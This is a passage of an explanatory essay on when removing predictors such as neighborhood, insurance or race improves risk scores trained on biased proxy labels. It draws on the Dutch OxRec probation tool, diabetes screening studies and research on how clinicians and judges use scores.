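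The Dutch probation service's tool, OxRec, uses both a neighborhood score and income to predict reoffending. In parliamentary answers, the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), the state secretary for justice says that the developers chose predictors that research has linked to reoffending. The state secretary agrees that ignoring such factors could make risk estimates less realistic, and says that the service will remove them only if they cause unjustified discrimination. If that research measured reoffending by official records, it shows that c is positive but not that b is more than half of c, so removing the neighborhood score could make the estimates of actual offending more realistic.

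OxRec also shows how not to drop a predictor. The original Swedish model included migration background. According to *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering*, a report by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie JenV), the probation service removed this predictor by giving everyone 30.75% of its weight. That percentage is the share of Swedish prisoners with a migration background. The inspectorate objects that removing a variable requires retraining the model, because its weights depend on one another.

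Theorem 1 also compares retrained models, so it doesn't cover this shortcut. In the arrest model with β = 0, fixing neighborhood at its average would give the prediction 0.076·A₀, with a root mean squared error of 0.991 on behavior. That is slightly worse than the retrained model's 0.989 but much better than the full model's 1.068. In February 2026, the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security announced that OxRec was on hold until the service had made all the planned improvements.

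### Can developers justify anything they like?

If nobody can check b, a developer can assume it is large to justify keeping a predictor, or small to justify dropping it. Using all the available data might seem more objective because it leaves less room for such choices.

But including a predictor also relies on an assumption about b. In the linear case, including it improves predictions of the true outcome only if b is more than half of c. A developer who includes everything assumes, usually without saying so, that this holds for the predictors taken together. A developer who excludes all location data, or generally prefers simpler models, for the sake of accuracy assumes the opposite. In Stanford HAI's article, Nyarko says that excluding "certain data" can improve predictions when only a proxy is available, but which data to exclude depends on b.

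This reply gives developers a reason to publish their assumptions, though it doesn't make them any easier to verify. A criminologist can dispute the claim that people from one area are less than 5 percentage points more likely to offend than others with the same age and record, and might find evidence against it. A statement that the model uses all available data, or that a predictor is associated with rearrest, gives the criminologist nothing comparable to test. Developers can also guard against choosing a convenient assumption by stating the range they consider plausible before they know which model it favors. If the range includes values on both sides of the break-even point, they can't claim that accuracy determines whether to keep the predictor, and should give their other reasons for keeping or dropping it.

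## When is keeping the predictor, or another remedy, better?

Besides dropping neighborhood, a developer has other ways to improve the arrest model's predictions of behavior, and several of them keep neighborhood in some form. The table compares the options at β = 0, where neighborhood has no relation to behavior, and at β = 0.4, where people in heavily policed neighborhoods actually offend more. The figures follow from the model equations of Zanger-Tishler and colleagues.

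| Remedy | Squared error, β = 0 | Squared error, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Train on arrests with neighborhood (full model) | 1.140 | 0.842 |
| Train with neighborhood, then fix it at its average | 0.981 | 0.937 |
| Subtract from the past record the part that neighborhood predicts | 0.980 | 0.976 |
| Train on arrests without neighborhood (reduced model) | 0.978 | 0.853 |
| Train on behavior without neighborhood | 0.974 | 0.853 |
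| Train on behavior with neighborhood | 0.970 | 0.803 |

### A better label

When the label is behavior itself, including neighborhood improves the predictions even at β = 0, because the model can use neighborhood to correct the past record for the effect of policing.

Under the exact condition, every predictor that adds information about the true outcome is worth keeping when the label is perfect, because there is no label error to explain. A somewhat better label may not be enough to justify keeping a predictor. At β = 0, the error slope on neighborhood is 0.446 and the true slope is 0.076 in absolute value, so a new label would have to remove about 83% of the error slope before neighborhood was worth including.

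The health-care audit by Obermeyer and colleagues showed how much changing the label can help. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* proposes comparing candidate labels before choosing one, by measuring how learnable each group's data are. When total costs defined high risk, high-risk Black and White patients differed by 0.47 on this measure. When active chronic conditions defined it, the 95% confidence interval for the difference was −0.04 to 0.16, which includes zero. Differences remained among lower-risk patients, though, and similar scores across groups don't prove that a label measures need accurately.

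### Modeling the label error

A developer who must use the proxy label can try to model how it arises. The measurement models of Mikhaeil and colleagues use one equation to describe how the true outcome depends on the predictors and another to describe how the proxy label depends on the true outcome. The models are Bayesian, so the developer states beliefs about the unknown quantities as probability distributions (priors), then updates them with the data.

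Mikhaeil and colleagues tried this on the arrest model. Their measurement model predicted behavior with lower error than both the full and the reduced model at every β, and about as well as a model trained on behavior. Its errors were also unrelated to neighborhood. With this remedy, neighborhood should stay in the model, because removing it made the predictions slightly less accurate and the errors were again correlated with neighborhood.

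But the model had a lot of help in this test. Its equations matched those that generated the data, and its priors for β and γ were centered on the true values, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Mikhaeil and colleagues show that the records determine the sum α + βγ but not β and γ separately. In the example with β = 0, that sum is 0.4. If γ is 0.4, a β of 0.4 and an α of 0.24 would produce exactly the same records. For that γ, the best weight on neighborhood is β − 0.076, which is −0.076 if β is 0 and +0.324 if β is 0.4.

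Any mistake in the assumed β carries over in full to that weight and adds its square to the squared error. At β = 0, dropping neighborhood gives a squared error only 0.009 above that of the best possible prediction, so the measurement model beats dropping neighborhood only if the assumed β is within about 0.095 of the truth. A developer whose guesses scattered around the truth with a standard deviation of 0.1 would fall outside that range about a third of the time, and more arrest records would not help. In the exact condition, an incorrect measurement model replaces the label error with a new error instead of removing it.

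Mikhaeil and colleagues tested wrong values of β and γ. An error in either one reduced accuracy, and getting β right mattered most for avoiding systematic errors by neighborhood. They concede that it may be unrealistic to expect developers to know enough about crime, but argue that a measurement model at least lets developers vary assumptions that a regression on arrests leaves implicit.

Mikhaeil and colleagues had better information for their second example. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) asks Americans whether a doctor has ever diagnosed them with diabetes and also tests their blood. An earlier study had estimated that 16% of diabetics with health insurance, and 29% of those without, were undiagnosed. Mikhaeil and colleagues trained their measurement model on diagnoses and built in these two percentages by assuming that the disease must be more severe before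 an uninsured person gets a diagnosis. The model classified 86.2% of people correctly, compared with 85.8% for ordinary regressions and 86.1% for a regression trained on the true outcome.

Mikhaeil and colleagues say that including insurance as a predictor makes the ordinary regression worse, and their charts show that the regression then underestimates uninsured people's risk by more. But in their table of scores, the regressions with and without insurance differ only in the share of people classified as diabetic who really are, which is 57.3% when insurance is included and 57.4% when it isn't.

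The exact condition suggests why. Suppose insured and uninsured people who are otherwise alike both have a true diabetes rate of 14%. Doctors would then have diagnosed 11.8% of the insured and 9.9% of the uninsured. The whole gap is label error, so insurance should go. But if a fifth of people are uninsured, including it raises the squared error by only about 0.00005. For an uninsured person, the full model predicts 9.9%, the reduced model 11.4%, and the truth is 14%. Dropping insurance is the right choice between the two models, and it leaves most of the problem in place. (The correction has its own price, since somebody first had to test people without a diagnosis to find out how many cases doctors miss.)

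### Training with a predictor and averaging it out

Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed another approach in 2011 for variables such as race that a score may not be allowed to use. The developer trains the model with the variable included, then gives everyone its average value when calculating scores. Including the variable in training keeps the other predictors from picking up its effect, and using the average keeps a person's own value from directly affecting their score.

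The Dutch probation service took a similar shortcut with migration background. The inspectorate objected that the service had left the other weights unchanged, but leaving them unchanged is the purpose of Pope and Sydnor's approach.

Averaging out a predictor after training can work very well. Suppose a developer wants to remove policing from a model and retain two predictors, an accurate measure of behavior and the population density of the person's area. Density has a correlation of 0.8 with policing and no relation to behavior. The true outcome equals the measure of behavior, the proxy label equals behavior plus policing, and every predictor has a variance of 1. The full model predicts behavior plus policing, so its squared error on the true outcome is 1. If the developer drops policing and retrains, density partly substitutes for it with a weight of 0.8, and the error is 0.64. If the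 developer instead averages policing out of the full model, the predictions depend only on behavior and the error is zero.

In the arrest model, averaging out is slightly worse than dropping. When the past record is the only predictor of behavior, its best weight is 0.16. The reduced model's weight of 0.224 is too high, and the 0.076 left after averaging is too low by slightly more. Both scores rank people identically because they depend only on the past record. At β = 0.4, averaging out does much worse because there is now a real difference between neighborhoods, and the record can no longer stand in for it.

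The exact condition compares two trained models, so it doesn't cover averaging out. That method is still most likely to work when the candidate predictor explains much of the label error and little of the true outcome.

### Making the other predictors uncorrelated with it

A developer can also remove the candidate predictor's influence from the retained predictors. In the arrest model at β = 0, each standard deviation of policing adds 0.4 to the average past record, so the developer subtracts 0.4·Z from everyone's record before training. The resulting score, 0.076·(A₀ − 0.4·Z), is uncorrelated with neighborhood.

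This score also ranks people in the same order as the best prediction of behavior, 0.190·(A₀ − 0.4·Z), so of the two people with the same record, it correctly gives the higher score to the one from the lightly policed neighborhood. Its squared error is slightly higher than the reduced model's only because its predictions vary too little.

A score that has no correlation with neighborhood predicts poorly when neighborhoods really differ, because it can't reflect that difference, however large. At β = 0.4 its error is 0.976, barely better than giving everyone the average, while the full model's is 0.842.

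Once the past record is uncorrelated with neighborhood, it no longer affects either slope on neighborhood, so the exact condition gives the same threshold as for a model without the record. Restoring neighborhood helps if β is above 0.25. The method also requires the developer to know each person's neighborhood when calculating the score. A rule against using a variable like race would therefore prohibit this remedy too.

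### The dispute over race in medical scores

The most heated argument about dropping a predictor concerns race in medicine. Manski and colleagues apply their general theorem to it and conclude that patients of all races are better off when clinicians use race along with everything else they observe. In their hypothetical example, Black patients do best at a treatment intensity of 4, with a health score of 8, and White patients do best at an intensity of 2, with a score of 10. Treating everyone at 3.5 eliminates the disparity but lowers both groups' scores to 7.75.

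Critics object to using race as a predictor for different reasons. According to Manski and colleagues, some say that race is a social category and so a poor guide to biology, or that using it will direct care away from minority patients. The health economist Andrew Briggs accepts that the best decisions use every variable associated with the outcome, but argues that race "is not the same as every other covariate." Jones, another critic, says in an EDU Ledger article that doctors who use race set a precedent for treating it as real. In *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues (2023) call for considering social conditions and structural racism instead of using race as a stand-in for biology.

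Older formulas for estimating kidney function included a race term that could make Black patients' kidneys appear healthier, which might delay treatment or a place on the transplant list. A task force of two American kidney organizations recommended that laboratories switch immediately to a formula without race. But Manski and colleagues cite evidence that the race term had increased Black patients' access to metformin, a diabetes drug that doctors withhold when kidney function seems too low. They also cite an analysis in which many race-free formulas misclassified more patients. The exception was a formula that used a different blood marker, cystatin, and adding race to it did not improve the predictions further.

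The exact condition implies that adding race cannot improve a model that already includes the information race carries about the true outcome. Manski and his coauthor John Mullahy themselves consider race necessary only until doctors have better measures of things such as genes and exposure to pollution.

Much of the disagreement is about goals rather than accuracy. Manski and colleagues want the best expected health for each patient, and they would reduce disparities at an earlier stage, through policies such as preventive care and minimum wages. Someone who cares about the size of the disparities, or about what a race term communicates, can accept their theorem and still oppose including race in the score. The exact condition does not account for either concern.

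Anna Zink, Ziad Obermeyer and Emma Pierson found in 2024 that including race can correct for predictors that are less reliable for some groups, such as family history in colorectal cancer risk scores. In an invented example, 20% of people in each of two equally large groups have a family history of a cancer. People with a family history have a 6% risk, and everyone else has a 2% risk. Group A's records are complete, but half of the family histories are missing from group B's records. Among people with no recorded history, the true risk is therefore 2% in group A but 2.44% in group B, where some of them do have a family history. A model without group membership predicts about 2.24% for both.

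Group membership has no effect on the disease here, but it still improves the predictions. The error is in a predictor and the label is accurate, so under the exact condition, group membership should stay in the model. If doctors also miss some of group B's cancers, the label becomes a proxy. Among people with no recorded history, group membership remains useful as long as doctors miss fewer than about 18% of those cancers. Above that rate, group B appears safer.

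### Race and diabetes screening

Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing equitable algorithms*, used the NHANES data to measure what race adds as a predictor. They trained models on about 18,000 adults, counting people as diabetic if they had a positive blood test or a doctor's diagnosis. Following earlier work, they assumed that screening benefits patients whose risk is above 1.5%.

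With only age and body mass index (BMI), the model overestimated risk for White patients and underestimated it for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients. It estimated a risk of about 1.15% for a 30-year-old Asian patient with a BMI of 21.5, but the actual risk for such patients was close to 2%. For a 40-year-old White patient with a BMI of 20.5, it estimated 1.9% instead of 1.3%. Both patients would get the wrong screening recommendation. Nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of White patients would have one they didn't need. Adding race to the model largely corrected these errors.

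Two of the same researchers, Madison Coots and Sharad Goel, later became less enthusiastic about the benefits of including race. In an interview with Harvard Kennedy School, Coots says that they first tried to build an accurate diabetes model without race, using social conditions, family history and biomarkers, and found it very hard. They then studied breast cancer, lung cancer and cardiovascular disease with Soroush Saghafian and David Kent. Including race improved the predictions, but often improved patients' outcomes only slightly.

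These findings are compatible because race changes the recommendation mainly for patients near the threshold, where screening makes little difference. If the net benefit is proportional to the distance from the threshold, the Asian patient with a 2% risk gains 0.5 units from the right decision. A patient with a 10% risk gains 8.5 units, but both models would recommend screening that patient.

So far the label has been close to the true outcome. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also trained a model on doctors' diagnoses alone, again with age, BMI and race. It underestimated the risk for every group, and most severely for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. Including race therefore doesn't repair a biased label. They don't report how a model trained on diagnoses performs without race, but we can estimate this roughly from the exact condition.

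Among patients to whom the race-blind model gave a 1% risk, about 0.5% of White patients and 1.6% of Asian patients had diabetes. Suppose doctors had diagnosed 84% of the White cases and 71% of the Asian cases, which are the rates for insured and uninsured people. The recorded rates would then be 0.42% and 1.14%. In percentage points, the true slope is 1.1 and the error slope is about −0.4, so race should stay in the model. Keeping race would do harm only if doctors detected diabetes in Asian patients at less than about 31% of the rate for White patients.

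Thus, even with the same survey and the same proxy label, it can be better to exclude one predictor and keep another. Excluding insurance is better if it reveals little about who has diabetes, but keeping race is better because the true differences between racial groups are much larger than the differences in diagnosis. Even so, the Asian patients in this example would have a predicted risk of 1.14% and a true risk of 1.6%, so they would still miss a worthwhile screening.

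The true outcome also depends on what the model is used for. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* compares emergency department models with and without race, and suggests that race may be more suitable for checking a model's fairness than for making its predictions. If a hospital uses the model to predict how many beds it will need, admission is the true outcome, so there is no label error. If doctors use the model's predictions to decide whom to admit, past admissions become a proxy for need, and the case for including race depends on how evenly earlier doctors made those decisions.

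### Traces in the other predictors

Another objection to dropping a variable is that the model may still infer it from the remaining data. In the admissions experiment, the text of an application revealed the applicant's gender almost perfectly. *Bias in vital signs?* reports that models can also learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

The change in accuracy from dropping a candidate predictor, Δ = (s² − b²)v, depends on v, the variation in that predictor among people with the same retained predictors. If the retained predictors completely determine the candidate, v is zero and the full and reduced models make the same predictions. In the arrest model, v is 0.84 and dropping neighborhood lowers the squared error by 0.162. If other retained predictors reduced v to 0.05 without changing the slopes, dropping neighborhood would lower the error by only about 0.01.

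A developer in this position would also have to drop the stand-ins, each of which may contain useful information. Vital signs, for example, clearly belong in a medical score. Averaging the variable out has an advantage over dropping it here, but it too becomes unreliable when the retained predictors almost determine the variable, because the training data then provide little basis for separating its effect from theirs.

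### When a person makes the final decision

All the comparisons so far measure the error of the score. Often, though, a judge or doctor sees the score before making the decision, and usually knows things about the person that the model left out. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows that withholding group information from the score can widen disparities in this setting.

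In their model, the decision-maker starts out believing that the gap between two groups is larger than it is. A score that ignores group membership corrects the decision-maker's estimate of the overall average but provides no information about the gap, so the exaggerated belief remains. Suppose a manager thinks that one group performs 10 points better than another, when the true gap is 2. After seeing only combined averages, the manager still assumes a gap of 10. If the manager instead sees separate averages and gives them three times the weight of the earlier belief, the assumed gap falls to (10 + 3 × 2)/4 = 4. With enough data it approaches 2, unless the manager was completely certain of the initial belief.

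Gillis and colleagues tested this with 1,241 online participants, who guessed how well other people had done on a math test. Participants saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, along with the average score of similar test-takers. Some saw averages that combined men and women, and others saw separate averages for men and women. In preliminary results, participants who saw combined averages guessed that women had done worse than men overall, although women had done better. With separate averages, the difference between guesses for men and women was close to zero.

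That result weights the profiles to match the actual test-takers, among whom fewer women than men had a four-year college degree. Participants with combined averages rated men and women of similar age and education about equally, while those with separate averages rated the women higher. Participants seem to have misjudged how education relates to performance for each gender, rather than assuming that women were worse at math.

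The labels in this experiment were real test scores. With a proxy label, the decision-maker would learn the proxy's gap from separate predictions instead of the true one. The exact condition covers this case after a small change, which follows from combining it with the large-sample result of Gillis and colleagues. Let δ now be the slope on Z that the decision-maker already believes. A decision-maker who sees the reduced score keeps δ, which is wrong by |δ − b|, while one who sees the full score adopts the proxy slope c, which is wrong by |s|. Withholding Z improves the decisions if |δ − b| is smaller than |s|. The original condition is the special case in which δ is zero.

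In the arrest model at β = 0, the true slope is −0.076 and the error slope is 0.446. A judge who believes the slope is 0.1 is off by about 0.18, which is less than the error slope, and will decide better without neighborhood in the score. If the judge believes the slope is 0.6, the error is about 0.68, so including neighborhood would be an improvement even in a score trained on biased arrests. A developer choosing predictors therefore needs to know both how neighborhood relates to the true outcome and what the score's users already believe about that relationship.
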